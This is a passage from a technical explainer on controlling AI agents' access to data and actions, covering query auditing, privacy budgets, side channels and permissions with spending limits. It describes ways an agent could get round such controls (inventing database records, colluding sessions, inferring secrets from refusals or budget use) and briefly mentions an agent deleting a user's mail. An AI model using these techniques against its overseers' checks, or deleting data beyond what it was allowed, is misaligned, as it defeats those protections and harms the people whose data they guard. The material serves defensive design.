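Agents also make prior knowledge and collusion more likely. An agent that reads a customer's email before querying the database may already know several of the values in a group. If the software keeps a separate history for each session or sub-agent, one agent can act as several colluding users without a second person having to agree.

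An agent that can add records to the database creates a further problem. Denning and colleagues assume that nobody changes the database during an attack, but such an agent could invent a second female computer science professor with a salary of $1K. The group would then have two members, so the database would answer a single query for their total salary with $16K. Subtracting the invented $1K gives Dodd's salary, $15K, without a tracker.

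All these controls protect facts, but they don't limit what an agent does with its other tools. OpenClaw could delete Yue's mail without learning anything it wasn't supposed to know. A running total, however, protects money much better than a count of queries protects secrets. Repeating a query reveals nothing new, whereas repeating a $500 payment costs another $500. Subtracting one permitted answer from another can also reveal a secret, but if an agent may spend $500 in total and the counter works, no combination of payments will let it spend more.

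## Deciding each query from the record of earlier ones

An agent that asks for the total debt in Leeds, and then for the same total without one resident, can subtract to find that resident's debt. Query auditing is based on what such answers reveal together, not on the number of queries. The database logs every query and answer, and before it answers a new query, a program called an auditor checks whether the answer, combined with earlier ones, would allow a forbidden inference. If it would, the database refuses. As Adam and Wortmann note, the answers users do get are exact. Auditing also refuses fewer harmless queries than limiting overlap does, because it allows overlapping groups as long as the difference between them doesn't expose anyone.

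### Checking afterwards or checking first

Offline auditing checks whether a finished batch of queries disclosed anything. Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2008), in *Auditing SQL Queries*, ask whether a batch of answered queries is suspicious with respect to the part of a database that should have stayed confidential. They consider several definitions of "suspicious", which differ in how reliably they detect a disclosure and how much computing they need.

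Online auditing allows or refuses each query as it arrives, so it can prevent a disclosure. An agent that sends ten queries a second could finish long before a nightly offline audit began, though the company could still use the audit to identify which customers to notify.

An online auditor can run the offline check before releasing each answer. It computes the true answer, provisionally adds it to the log, and refuses the query if forbidden information could then be deduced from the log. This method works for totals but fails badly for some other statistics.

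### Totals as equations

Adam and Wortmann describe a method for totals, Audit Expert, which Chin and Özsoyoglu published in 1982. It treats each answer as an equation. Suppose a user asks for the combined salary of Adams and Baker and gets $35K, then asks for Baker and Cook and gets $40K. The auditor stores one row per query, with a 1 for each person in the group and columns in the order Adams, Baker, Cook. It then simplifies the rows by adding and subtracting them:

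$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new top row lets the user work out that Adams earns $5K less than Cook. A simplified row with only one non-zero entry would let the user calculate the corresponding person's salary. There is no such row here, so both answers were safe.

The user now asks for the combined salary of Adams and Cook, which is the row $(1, 0, 1)$. Adding it to the top row gives $(2, 0, 0)$, so the answer would reveal Adams's salary, and the auditor refuses. The answer would have been $45K. Subtracting the $5K difference leaves $40K, which is twice Adams's salary of $20K, and the user could then work out the other two salaries. The same check blocks the tracker attack on Dodd.

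With $n$ people, the auditor can give at most $n-1$ answers that don't follow from earlier ones, because $n$ independent equations would determine everybody's salary. This built-in limit doesn't reset while the data stay the same, and repeated queries don't count toward it.

The order of the queries also affects how much the user learns. If the user had started with the total for all three people, the auditor would have had to refuse every pair, and the user would have got one useful answer instead of two. Adam and Wortmann report that choosing which queries to answer so that users learn as much as possible is NP-complete, which means no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

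Audit Expert's own check is much easier, but its running time can grow with the square of the number of records. For the support desk's 100,000 customers, that means about 10 billion steps per query, or ten seconds at a billion steps a second. The matrix could also reach about 10 billion entries, whereas a plain counter stores one number. If users can only query ranges of customers from a fixed ordering, such as customers 2,000 to 5,000, the check takes about 100,000 steps, as long as there are fewer queries than customers.

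### What a refusal gives away

The auditor could refuse the query about Adams and Cook without knowing any salaries, because the decision depended only on who was in each group. With other statistics, whether an answer is safe can depend on the answer itself. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim showed in *Simulatable auditing* (2005) that the refusal can then reveal the secret.

In *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov gives an example that he credits to Nissim. In a support desk version, a user asks for the total balance owed by three customers, gets $15, and then asks for the largest of the three balances. A balance can be negative because some customers overpay.

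The largest of the three balances must be at least $5, or they couldn't add up to $15. If it is more than $5, many combinations remain possible and the answer reveals nobody's balance. If it is exactly $5, all three customers must owe $5. An auditor that checks the true answer therefore refuses only when the largest balance is exactly $5, so a user who knows how the auditor works can conclude from a refusal that each customer owes $5.

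A refusal can also reveal balances when combined with a later answer. Suppose every balance lies between $0 and $100, and the rule forbids narrowing anyone's balance to a range of $1 or less. The user asks for the total of the first two balances, and the auditor refuses. It does so only if the total is at most $1 or at least $199, so both balances lie between $0 and $1 or both lie between $99 and $100. The user then asks for the total of the second and third balances, and an auditor that ignores its own refusals answers $50. The second balance therefore can't be $99 or more, so the first two are at most $1 each and the third is between $49 and $50.

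These examples are artificial, but the leak can be large. Kenthapadi reports in *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy* that an attacker could use some previously proposed auditors to expose a large fraction of the people in a database.

### Deciding without the secret

To remedy this, Kenthapadi and colleagues base each decision only on what the user already knows. An auditor is simulatable if a program could make the same decisions from the earlier queries, the earlier answers and the new query, without access to the data. The user then learns nothing from a refusal, because they could have predicted it.

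Let $h$ be the log of earlier queries and answers, $q$ the new query and $a$ its true answer. The leaky auditor refuses when $h$ and $a$ together reveal a secret. A simulatable auditor can use the rule

$$\text{refuse } q \quad\text{if any answer } a' \text{ that is possible given } h \text{ would reveal a secret.}$$

In the example with the $15 total, a largest balance of $5 is always possible, so this auditor always refuses to give the largest balance. It refuses even if the three customers owe $2, $5 and $8, when the answer, $8, would expose nobody. A simulatable auditor has to refuse some queries whose answers would be safe, and for some statistics it refuses many. Suppose the larger of two customers' balances is $9, and the user asks for the larger of the first customer's balance and a third customer's. If the answer is below $9, the second customer must owe exactly $9. If it is above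 $9, it is the third customer's balance. Only an answer of exactly $9 would be safe, so the auditor has to refuse.

*Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* applies the same remedy to probabilities. For example, a rule protecting a person's age would reject a query if the answer would lead an attacker to assign a probability above 0.15 to any possible age, whether or not it is the true one. If the rule checked only the true age, a rejection would reveal that age whenever it was the only one whose probability could exceed 0.15.

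*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes an alternative in which the auditor works out everything that each refusal reveals and adds it to the log. In the example with balances from $0 to $100, the log would then include what the first refusal revealed, so the auditor could refuse the next query. The log alone wouldn't help with the $15 total, because that refusal reveals everything at once. To prevent this, the auditor would have to work out what a refusal would reveal before issuing it.

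### Yes-or-no secrets

Many sensitive facts are yes or no, such as whether a customer has missed a payment. Linear algebra can't check these safely. Let $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$ each be 1 if a customer has missed a payment and 0 otherwise, and suppose the database has given three totals, which Shmatikov uses as an example:

$$x + y + w = 1, \qquad y + z = 1, \qquad x + z = 1.$$

If the values could be any numbers, these equations would have infinitely many solutions and nobody's value would be certain. But each value must be 0 or 1. The last two equations show that $x = y$, so the first becomes $2x + w = 1$. Therefore $x$ and $y$ must be 0, and $w$ and $z$ must be 1. The user has learned all four secrets, although Audit Expert would have allowed every query.

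In *Auditing Boolean Attributes* (2000), Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan found strong evidence that no efficient auditor exists for yes-or-no data in general. They give a fast method for queries about a range in one dimension, such as customers aged 30 to 40. With ranges in two dimensions, such as age and joining date, the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every NP-complete problem. NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and a program may still handle ordinary ones quickly.

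They also offer a faster check that is safe but may refuse harmless queries. It looks for pairs of customers, one with a 1 and the other with a 0, who appear in exactly the same queries. Swapping their values would leave every answer unchanged, so the answers can't reveal which of them missed a payment. If every customer has such a partner, the database can answer. But this check reads the hidden values, so its refusals can also leak information about them.

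A simulatable auditor, by contrast, can refuse too much. The total for a group of 50 customers could turn out to be 50, which would reveal that all of them missed a payment, so an auditor that considers every possible answer would have to refuse even the first query. Kenthapadi's thesis introduces a probabilistic definition of disclosure partly to avoid such limits, since it lets an auditor disregard extremely unlikely answers. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* lists both the amount of computation and the leak through refusals among the reasons auditing is a problematic way to protect data.

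### What an agent learns from a refusal

When a tool refuses an agent's request, the agent and anyone steering it learn something about where the boundary lies. A message such as "refused because this would reveal customer 4,711's balance" gives away more than it needs to. Vaguer wording doesn't solve the problem, because even a refusal without a reason can reveal information about the facts the decision depends on. In the example above, a bare refusal was enough to expose three balances.

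| Rule at the support desk | What the decision depends on | What a refusal tells the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Five records per ticket | The agent's own calls | Nothing it couldn't have counted |
| 1,000 records a day for all agents together | Other agents' calls as well | How much the others have read |
| Five different people per ticket | Which accounts share an owner | That this account belongs to a sixth person |
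| No records of customers under investigation | The investigation file | That this customer is under investigation |

An agent can count its own calls, so the company can openly state the limit and the remaining allowance. But if a rule refuses queries about customers in the investigation file, each refusal reveals that the customer is under investigation, and an agent that can try every customer number can assemble the whole list. It would be better to show the ordinary record for every customer and keep the investigation notes in a table that the agent can't read.

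Even a limit that only counts records can leak information if the size of a request depends on hidden data. Suppose the agent may open five more records and asks for every customer in Leeds who has missed a payment. If the tool runs the query, finds 30 matches and refuses, the agent learns that more than five customers match, without using any of its allowance. By changing the conditions, it could learn a lot from refusals alone. Reserving the allowance of five records before the query runs prevents this, because the decision to allow the query then doesn't depend on how many customers match.

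### Auditing or a plain budget

A large database can remain useful for honest work when its queries are audited. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, found that an auditor for totals can answer all but a few queries on large databases. This is plausible, because isolating one person takes either closely matched groups or a great many independent totals, and ordinary reports probably rarely involve either.

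But Audit Expert only prevents a user from learning a value for certain, and a good guess can also do harm. *AuditLock* (2026) simulates an attack on 400 hidden labels in which every query adds or subtracts each one at random.

| Queries | Result |
|---|---|
| 40 | 64% of labels correct on average |
| 200 | 84% of labels correct on average |
| 360 | All 400 correct in half of the runs |
| 400 | All 400 correct in every run |

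Guessing by coin toss would get about 50% right. Audit Expert's linear algebra, extended to allow minus signs, would almost certainly have allowed the first 399 queries, because 399 random equations in 400 unknowns normally leave every unknown undetermined. A limit of 40 queries would have kept the attacker to 64% right. An auditor works better against subtraction, where two queries can expose a customer in Leeds. It would refuse the second query, while the limit would allow both. A company that lets an agent ask for totals over groups it chooses has reason to use both an auditor and a query limit.

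Auditing is most likely to be worthwhile for a small database with one confidential column and few users, roughly the case where Adam and Wortmann thought it practical. A company with 300 employees might let an agent answer managers' questions about salary totals. The matrix would have at most 299 rows and 300 columns, so each check would take a fraction of a second. A limit of 20 queries would restrict honest managers more than auditing would, and would still let someone work out one person's salary by subtracting one total from another.

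Even there, the company would have to keep one log for all the managers to prevent collusion, so one manager's questions could cause the auditor to refuse another's. The auditor would also need a record of any salaries the agent had already seen in emails or other files. If the company hired one person in April, the auditor would have to refuse the new payroll total to anyone who had seen March's, because the difference would be the new employee's salary.

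For tools that return whole records, make payments or send messages, a plain budget remains the better choice.

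## Privacy budgets that run out

A database can add random noise to every answer instead of refusing some queries, so that subtracting one total from another no longer gives a resident's exact debt. But in 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small amounts of noise don't protect people if the database answers enough queries. Their result led to the idea of a privacy budget, which shrinks with each answer and can run out.

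### Rebuilding data from approximate answers

A few exact statistics can rule out most of the possibilities for the underlying data. *What is Aggregate?* (2021), a draft textbook chapter, gives the example of a census table showing that three men live on a block, with a median age of 30 and a mean of 34. Three ages between 0 and 122 can combine in 317,750 ways. Only 2,883 of these have the right median, and only 31 of those also have the right mean. A reconstruction attack applies the same reasoning to a whole database, looking for a set of records that fits all the published figures.

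Dinur and Nissim showed that this works with approximate figures too. Suppose a company has $n$ customers, each of whom either has or hasn't missed a payment. An attacker can ask how many customers in any chosen group have missed one, and every answer is within $\alpha n$ of the truth. If the attacker gets answers for all possible groups and finds a list of customers that fits them equally closely, the list is wrong about at most

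$$4\alpha n$$

customers. With 1,000 customers and answers within 10 of the truth, the attacker gets at least 960 customers right.

Suppose the list were wrong about more than 40 customers. Then more than 20 of the errors would be of the same kind, such as customers who missed a payment but are listed as reliable. One of the queries covers exactly those customers. The true count for that group is more than 20, and the list implies a count of zero. But the database's answer is within 10 of the true count, and the list's count is within 10 of the database's answer, so the true count and the list's count can't differ by more than 20, which is a contradiction.

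Nobody could ask about all $2^{1000}$ groups, but Dinur and Nissim also showed that a manageable number of queries is enough when the errors are smaller, on the scale of $\sqrt{n}$ (about 32 for 1,000 customers). A database that answers unlimited queries therefore has to give very inaccurate answers or eventually reveal most of its private data.

### What epsilon measures

Differential privacy, a definition from 2006, provides a unit for what each answer reveals. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, state it for any two databases $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one person's record. A randomised method $M$ of answering is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible answers,

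$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in S] + \delta.$$

If $\delta$ is zero and $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is 0.1, changing one customer's record can make any answer at most 10.5% more likely, because $e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$. Someone who sees the answer therefore learns little about that customer. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy, and $\delta$ allows for a small probability that the protection fails.

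For a count, the database can do this by adding random noise with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$, or 10 when epsilon is 0.1. A total needs more noise, in proportion to how much one person could change it. If every customer in Leeds owes between $0 and $1,000, their total debt needs noise with an average size of $10,000 at the same epsilon. That is only 0.5% of a true total of $2 million. But an agent that subtracts two such totals to find one resident's debt, which can't exceed $1,000, will be wrong by $15,000 on average.

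### How the losses add up

If the agent asks for the same count 100 times and averages the answers, the typical error falls to a tenth of its original size. Each answer therefore has to cost something. Under the simplest rule, basic composition, the costs add up:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_k.$$

The epsilons of successive answers add up because the probability factors multiply. If one hundred answers each have an epsilon of 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of a given set of answers by a factor of at most $(e^{0.1})^{100} = e^{10}$, so together they use 10 of the privacy budget.

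The total reaches 10 only if all 100 answers point toward the truth as strongly as possible. Because the noise is random, some answers will point away from it, and the losses partly cancel. A second rule, advanced composition, uses this to give a lower total in exchange for a small $\delta$. For $k$ queries at the same epsilon, it gives

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = k\,\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1) + \varepsilon\sqrt{2k \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

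With 100 queries, an epsilon of 0.1 and a $\delta$ of 0.00001, the first term is about 1.05 and the second about 4.80, for a total of about 5.85. The formula's advantage over simple addition grows with the number of queries. For ten queries, the formula gives 1.62, which is higher than the 1 given by simple addition.

Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's record and thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular customer missed a payment. If we ignore $\delta$, the total epsilon limits how confident the answers can make the attacker.

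| Total epsilon | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 5.85 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

These are upper limits, and most attackers would learn less. Still, a budget of 5.85 guarantees very little about a yes-or-no secret.

An agent usually chooses its next query after seeing the last answer, and it may also decide then how accurate the next answer needs to be. The standard rules allow it to choose queries this way, but they require the number of queries and the privacy loss from each to be fixed in advance. Rogers and colleagues removed this restriction with a privacy filter, which tracks the losses as they arise and stops the analysis before the total exceeds the budget. They prove that a filter can simply add up the losses. The advanced formula doesn't always give a valid limit when the losses are chosen along the way, but they provide a replacement that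 is worse only by a constant factor.

### What the spending gives away

In *Differential Privacy Under Fire*, Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan describe how two early systems, PINQ and Airavat, enforce a privacy budget. Each system calculates how much of the database's budget a query would use. If enough remains, it deducts that amount and returns a noisy answer. With a budget of 2, an agent could ask 20 questions that use 0.1 each. All users share the database's budget, so they can't get around it by pooling their answers.

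Haeberlen and colleagues found in 2011 that the privacy budget could reveal secrets. In their attack on PINQ, a query searches the records for one embarrassing fact and, if it finds it, runs a second query that uses extra budget. The noise hides the fact in the answer, but the attacker can learn it by checking how much budget is left. Airavat avoided this by working out how much budget a query would use before running it, so that the amount couldn't depend on the data.

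The time a query takes can reveal just as much. A query could always return zero but take an hour if John Doe has watched adult films and less than a second if he hasn't. Haeberlen and colleagues built Fuzz, a system that spends a fixed amount of time on each record and substitutes a default value if processing doesn't finish. Leaks like these can defeat even a strict budget. *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization* describes an attack on software released by Uber. The attack recovered millions of values perfectly with a budget below 1.

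*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a shared budget can also reveal what other people's queries found. Suppose several analysts each ask how many customers complained this week, and ask a follow-up question only if the number is high. A newcomer whose first query is refused because the shared budget has run out can infer that the number was probably high, without using any of their own allowance. Tholoniat and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to query caps and rate limits.

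*Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a similar leak in agent services. If many users' agents share a budget for tool calls, a user whose agent makes fewer calls than usual can infer that someone else is using the service heavily. This usually doesn't matter much, but inside a company it could reveal that the fraud team has started a large investigation.

### Using up a budget that others need

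When everyone shares a budget, anyone can use it up. Tholoniat and colleagues studied this problem in web advertising, where browser makers are developing a standard way to measure, without tracking people, whether ads lead to purchases. The browser records which ads its user has seen. When the user buys something, the shop's website can request an encrypted report, and a separate service combines many reports into noisy statistics. Each browser keeps one privacy budget for each advertiser and another that all advertisers share.

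In the tests, each advertiser can spend a privacy budget of 1, and all advertisers together can spend 8. A malicious website could send a visitor through eight of its own web addresses, have each spend its full allowance, and exhaust the shared budget in one visit. Any honest advertiser that requests a report later gets an empty one, which distorts its statistics.

Limiting the number of requests doesn't solve this well, because most ads never lead to a purchase and so use no privacy budget, but they would still count toward the limit. Limiting how fast the budget can fall stops a sudden attack but not a slow one. Big Bird instead sets quotas, measured in epsilon, for each site that shows ads and each site that sells things. It also limits how many new sites can draw on quotas after a single user action, such as a click. An attacker can buy more web addresses cheaply, but can't use up much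 of the budget without attracting real visitors.

Tholoniat and colleagues tested this by adding simulated attackers to real advertising data from 1.4 million devices. The table shows the median error in honest advertisers' statistics.

| Setup | Median error |
|---|---|
| No attack | 5.2% |
| Attack on a shared budget without quotas | 48.5% |
| Same attack with Big Bird's quotas | 5.5% |
| Attacker who knows every device's remaining quotas | 28.6% |

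The last attacker is deliberately unrealistic, so 28.6% is closer to a worst case than a forecast. The results also depend on the size of the quotas. When the quota for sites showing ads was 0.5, the error was 14.0% even without an attack, because honest sites used up their quotas. When the quota was 5, the ordinary attacker could again use up much of the shared budget, and the error was 20.1%. The draft web standard has since adopted Big Bird's method.

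The support desk's limit per ticket already works as a quota of this kind. The company could tie it to real customers by accepting tickets only from people with an order.

### How large a budget should be

The definition of epsilon doesn't set an acceptable value, and researchers choose very different ones. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) uses values between 0.01 and 0.1 for an agent that holds a patient's data and answers an adversary's questions. The advertising tests allow 8 for each device's data each day. These values protect different things, so they aren't directly comparable, but an epsilon of 8 gives a far weaker guarantee for whatever it protects.

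Tholoniat and colleagues set the budget according to how much honest advertisers need. In their data, a shared budget of 2 would cover the estimated needs of half the devices, 8 would cover 85% and 32 would cover 99%. This is practical, but it ties the budget to demand for the data rather than to how much harm a leak would do.

It's also unclear when a budget should refill. Haeberlen and colleagues write that once a database has used up its budget, "we must throw away the database" and never answer another query, which few companies would accept. The advertising standard gives each period's data, such as a week's, its own budget. This works for a fact that appears in only one week's data, but an illness might affect what someone looks at every week. A weekly budget of 8 then adds up to an epsilon of 416 over a year, which gives practically no protection.

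As with a rate limit, refilling a privacy budget does less harm when the information it protects goes out of date, like an account balance, than when it stays the same, like a date of birth.

### Google's budget for websites

Google's explainer *Privacy Budget* proposed a limit on how much each website could learn about a visitor's browser. Websites can identify people by combining details such as screen size, language and installed fonts, a practice called fingerprinting. The proposal was to estimate how much each detail reveals and add up what each site had read. Once a site exceeded the limit, the browser would return an error, a vague answer or the same answer for everyone. Google now marks the proposal as inactive, and Chrome's *Privacy Budget* page lists no browser that implemented it.

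This resembles an agent reading records more closely than a noisy database does, because the websites would have received exact values until the budget ran out. *Technical Comments on Privacy Budget* (Rescorla, 2021) explains why it was hard to decide how much of the budget each value should use. Learning that someone uses the Tor browser reveals much more than learning that they use Chrome, because far fewer people use Tor, so an average deduction for "browser type" would be wrong for both. Adding up deductions also gives the wrong total when details are related. Screen width and height usually go together, so a site that already has one gains little information from the other, but simple addition deducts the full amount for both. Correct deductions would require data on how often every combination of details occurs, and that table would be enormous and would itself contain sensitive information.

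A budget could also break websites unpredictably. If an advertising script on a page used up the budget first, a video call on the same page might fail. Mozilla's *Analysis of Google's Privacy Budget Proposal* adds that the order could depend on network speed, so a site might work for one visitor and fail for another. (Rescorla worked at Mozilla, whose Firefox competes with Chrome, so these aren't two independent opinions.)

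The budget could have become a new way to identify people. A site could use up each visitor's budget on a different combination of details, then later test which details it could still read. That combination would identify the visitor. Peter Snyder, a researcher at Brave, another browser maker, told Digiday that how someone spends the budget "is in itself a unique identifier".

Rescorla and Mozilla both recommend reducing what browsers reveal in the first place and blocking sites that abuse it.

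### Leakage budgets for agents

Several recent designs give AI agents a budget for disclosing private information. They differ mainly in what they count against the budget. *AVEC* (2025) counts epsilon, the standard measure of privacy loss in differential privacy. A program on the user's device answers a query locally if it can. Otherwise it assigns the query an amount of epsilon, based partly on how sensitive the query is, and adds noise to the query before sending it to a remote model. The user's settings determine the maximum total epsilon.

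*PlanTwin* (2026) gives each object a budget of points, which a local gatekeeper uses up as it discloses details about the object to a planning model in the cloud. Disclosing an object's type uses 0.5 points, and the gatekeeper reveals further details only when a tool needs them. Across 60 tasks, four different planning models used between 58% and 62% of the budget on average, and no object exceeded its limit. Removing personal details from the text and sending the rest scored only 16.5% on the same scale, even though this leaked raw content, because the points covered only the structured details that the gatekeeper disclosed.

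In *MNC*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) charge for estimated risk. Suppose an agent knows that its user is unavailable every Tuesday because of medical treatment, and another agent needs a time for a meeting. The first agent can send one free slot instead of the whole calendar. Before it sends anything, software estimates how much the message would help someone guess the secret, given all the earlier messages. If $\hat{r}(H)$ is the estimated risk after a history $H$, the charge for a new message $d$ is

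$$\max\{0,\ \hat{r}(H \text{ and } d) - \hat{r}(H)\}.$$

If the charges can't add up to more than $B$, the estimated risk can't rise by more than $B$ in total. This accounts for messages that are harmless separately but revealing together. It limits only the estimate, so an attacker who guesses better than the estimate assumes could learn more.

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that comes closest to having a budget with a proved meaning. In this system, ADLER, a small model on the user's device reads a private document, while a larger model in the cloud receives only what the user has approved, such as the question. The cloud model suggests each next word, and the device adjusts the suggestions to fit the document. A ledger counts the size of each adjustment against the budget in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. When the budget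 runs out, the device stops adjusting.

The guarantee limits an attacker's chance of guessing a secret, though it isn't standard differential privacy. A random six-digit code contains about 13.8 nats. With a budget of 4 nats, the cloud's chance of guessing the code is at most 34%. Reducing that to one in a thousand would require a budget of 0.006 nats. A budget of 16 nats provides no guarantee for the code, although none of the answers to 48 test questions asking for it revealed it. The budgets for separate answers add up, so the document's ledger has to carry over from one conversation to the next.

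Yuan and colleagues tested the system on school mathematics problems, hiding every number from the cloud model.

| Budget per answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 16 nats | 1% |
| 32 nats | 6% |
| 64 nats | 49% |
| Unlimited (71 nats used on average) | 75% |

On this task, any budget large enough to be useful was far too large to protect a short secret. Sending the full problems to the cloud solved 87% of them. On one set of questions about documents with short answers, a budget of 16 nats kept almost all of the benefit.

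In another method, the cloud model wrote a program without seeing the numbers, and the user's device ran it on the real ones. This solved 69% of the problems and disclosed nothing about the numbers. Where possible, redesigning the task this way is better than rationing disclosure, just as a narrower permission is better than a numerical limit.

### What carries over to records and messages

Differential privacy suits an agent that only writes reports, such as the one on 200 towns that a 20-query limit would block. If the agent counts unpaid bills in each town at an epsilon of 0.1, the whole report uses an epsilon of only 0.1, because each customer's bill affects only one town's count. Each count would be off by about 10 on average, which is tolerable if a typical town has 100 unpaid bills, but not if it has five.

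A privacy budget doesn't suit the agent that answers tickets. If customer 4,711 asks what they owe, an answer with $10,000 of noise is useless. An exact answer has no finite epsilon, because a balance of $40 always produces "$40" and a balance of $50 never does. Even one exact answer therefore exceeds the budget.

A looser guarantee is available for exact records. *L3M* (2026), a design for running agents, measures private information when the agent reads it, because an agent can't leak more than it has read. If an agent reads 64 bytes of private data and then sends two 50-byte requests, it has leaked at most 64 bytes, not 100. Likewise, an agent limited to reading five records per ticket can't leak more than five records' worth of customer data from that ticket. A byte limit restricts how much information an agent can leak, but not how important that information is.

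*L3M* also notes that a choice among $N$ options carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. If the support agent could only choose among 256 standard replies, each reply would reveal at most 8 bits, no matter how much the agent had read.

There is no comparable theory for sending messages or deleting files. Privacy losses add up because epsilon limits a change in probabilities, and those limits multiply in a known way, but nobody has a similar rule for how much harm the hundredth email adds to the first 99. It might annoy one more customer, or it might complete a fraud that needed 100 recipients. A company can still copy the accounting by deducting each message, before it is sent, from one total that all its agents share. But a budget of 100 messages only counts messages, and the company has to choose the number by judging what the task needs.

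## Writing amounts into the permission

To limit an agent to 100 messages, a company has to include that number in the agent's permission and have a program subtract from it as the agent sends them. The usual permission formats support neither. An OAuth scope for sending mail, for example, has no field for a number and doesn't change as the agent sends messages.

### Permissions that change with use

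In 2004 Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu, two computer security researchers, published a general model of permissions that can run down, which they called usage control. In ordinary access control, an administrator changes a user's attributes, such as their role. In usage control, exercising a right can change them too, and later decisions depend on the new values. Prepaid access is a simple case. For a subject $s$, an object $o$ and a right $r$, the system

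$$\text{allows the use if } \text{credit}(s) \ge \text{value}(o,r), \text{ and sets } \text{credit}(s) := \text{credit}(s) - \text{value}(o,r).$$

The support agent could start each ticket with a credit of five, and each customer record would cost one.

The model lets a system subtract before, during or after the use. Subtracting before works if the price is fixed, and subtracting afterwards works for metered services, where the price depends on how long the use lasted. A system that keeps updating the attributes during the use can cut it off partway. The bulk job that copied Cloudflare's support cases ran for more than three minutes. A database that counted cases as it copied them could have stopped the job after 500, even if nobody knew at the start how many it would copy.

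Kevin Bowers, Lujo Bauer and colleagues started from logic instead, in *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems* (2007). In the systems they worked on, a person who wants to open a door sends a formal proof that he or she may open it, with signed statements as the premises. In ordinary logic, a premise stays true however often a proof uses it. If a manager signs the statement "this agent may issue a refund", the agent can use it to prove that it may issue a refund on Monday and another on Tuesday.

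Linear logic treats premises as resources. If $A$ is the manager's statement and $B$ is the right to issue a refund, the rule

$$A \multimap B$$

turns one $A$ into one $B$, and the $A$ is then gone. An agent that should issue three refunds needs three copies of $A$.

Linear logic makes the amount part of what a permission means, but a signed statement is a file that anyone can copy. Bowers and colleagues therefore had each consumable credential name a ratifier, a program that tracks how many uses remain and has to confirm each one. They also kept failed attempts from using up credentials. If a refund needs one credential from the manager and one from the finance department, and the agent has already used up the finance credential, the refund will fail, but the manager's credential should remain usable.

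### Payments with a stated amount

Banks have the most practical experience with writing amounts into permissions. The internet standard RFC 9396, *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (2023), lets an app send a structured description of what it wants to do instead of just a scope. In one example, the app asks to pay 123.50 euros to "Merchant A". The bank can show the customer those details, and the resulting access token covers only that payment.

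RFC 9396 lets each service define its own types of request. The fields it suggests for every type include actions, locations and kinds of data, but none is for a quantity. A mail service could add a field for the maximum number of recipients and issue a token with that field set to 50. The token wouldn't change as the agent sent mail, so the service would also have to store how many of the 50 the agent had used.

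British banks keep such a record for variable recurring payments, part of the country's open banking system. A customer consents to an app making future payments, with a maximum for each payment and for each period, such as a month. With limits of £100 per payment and £300 per month, the app can make three payments of £100, and the bank refuses a fourth that month. The consent specifies whether the month runs from the day the customer agreed or follows the calendar. If it follows the calendar, the bank reduces the first month's limit in proportion to the days left, so a customer who agrees on 16 June starts with £150. The limit still has the weakness of any fixed window, because the app can take £300 on 31 July and another £300 on 1 August.

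The bank is responsible for the limits in this system because every payment has to pass through it. Payment systems for agents don't always have such an obvious place to keep the count. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. A user who won't be present for a purchase can sign a mandate in advance, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry time.

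The signature proves what the user agreed to, but not whether the agent has already spent the money. Suppose a user signs a mandate for concert tickets up to $200, and the agent presents it to two shops at once. Each shop can check the signature and the price, then sell the agent $200 of tickets. To prevent this, a company that handles both payments has to notice that they rely on the same mandate. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, makes this easier by limiting each payment credential to one purchase from one merchant, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The payment company then only has to record whether the credential has been used.

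### What happens when the limit is optional

Ethereum, a public blockchain, has had allowances for software since 2015. Its ERC-20 standard lets someone who holds a digital currency approve another program to spend up to a stated amount. Each time the program spends some, the currency's code normally checks the allowance and subtracts the amount spent. The allowance is a budget because it doesn't refill after a set period. The same code keeps track of both the money and the remaining allowance.

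Changing the allowance can let a program take more than the owner intended. If an owner lowers it from 100 units to 50, a program that notices the pending change can take 100 units before it applies and another 50 afterwards, for a total of 150. The standard therefore recommends setting the allowance to zero before setting a new one. Similarly, when a manager cuts an agent's budget from 100 messages to 50, someone has to decide whether the 50 includes the messages already sent.

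The owner can also approve the largest number the system can represent, $2^{256}-1$, which in effect sets no limit. In *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (2022), Dabao Wang and colleagues found that of 25.4 million approvals up to July 2021, 15.2 million, or 60%, were unlimited.

Most of those owners probably never considered the amount. Wang and colleagues also examined 22 popular applications and 9 wallets, the programs people use to manage their currency. All 22 applications asked for unlimited approval, and only 5 of the 31 interfaces let the user change the amount. Developers did this because each new approval takes the user another step and costs a transaction fee. But if an attacker later takes control of the application, the user can lose everything they hold in that currency, not just the amount they meant to trade.

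The same incentives apply to agents. The developer usually proposes the permission, a low limit leads to more interruptions, and the user bears most of the loss if the limit is too high. The 60% figure suggests that an optional amount field achieves little if the software fills it in with "unlimited". The figure comes from currency traders in 2021, so it can't predict what share of agent permissions would be unlimited.

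### Adding up earlier calls in Dogwood

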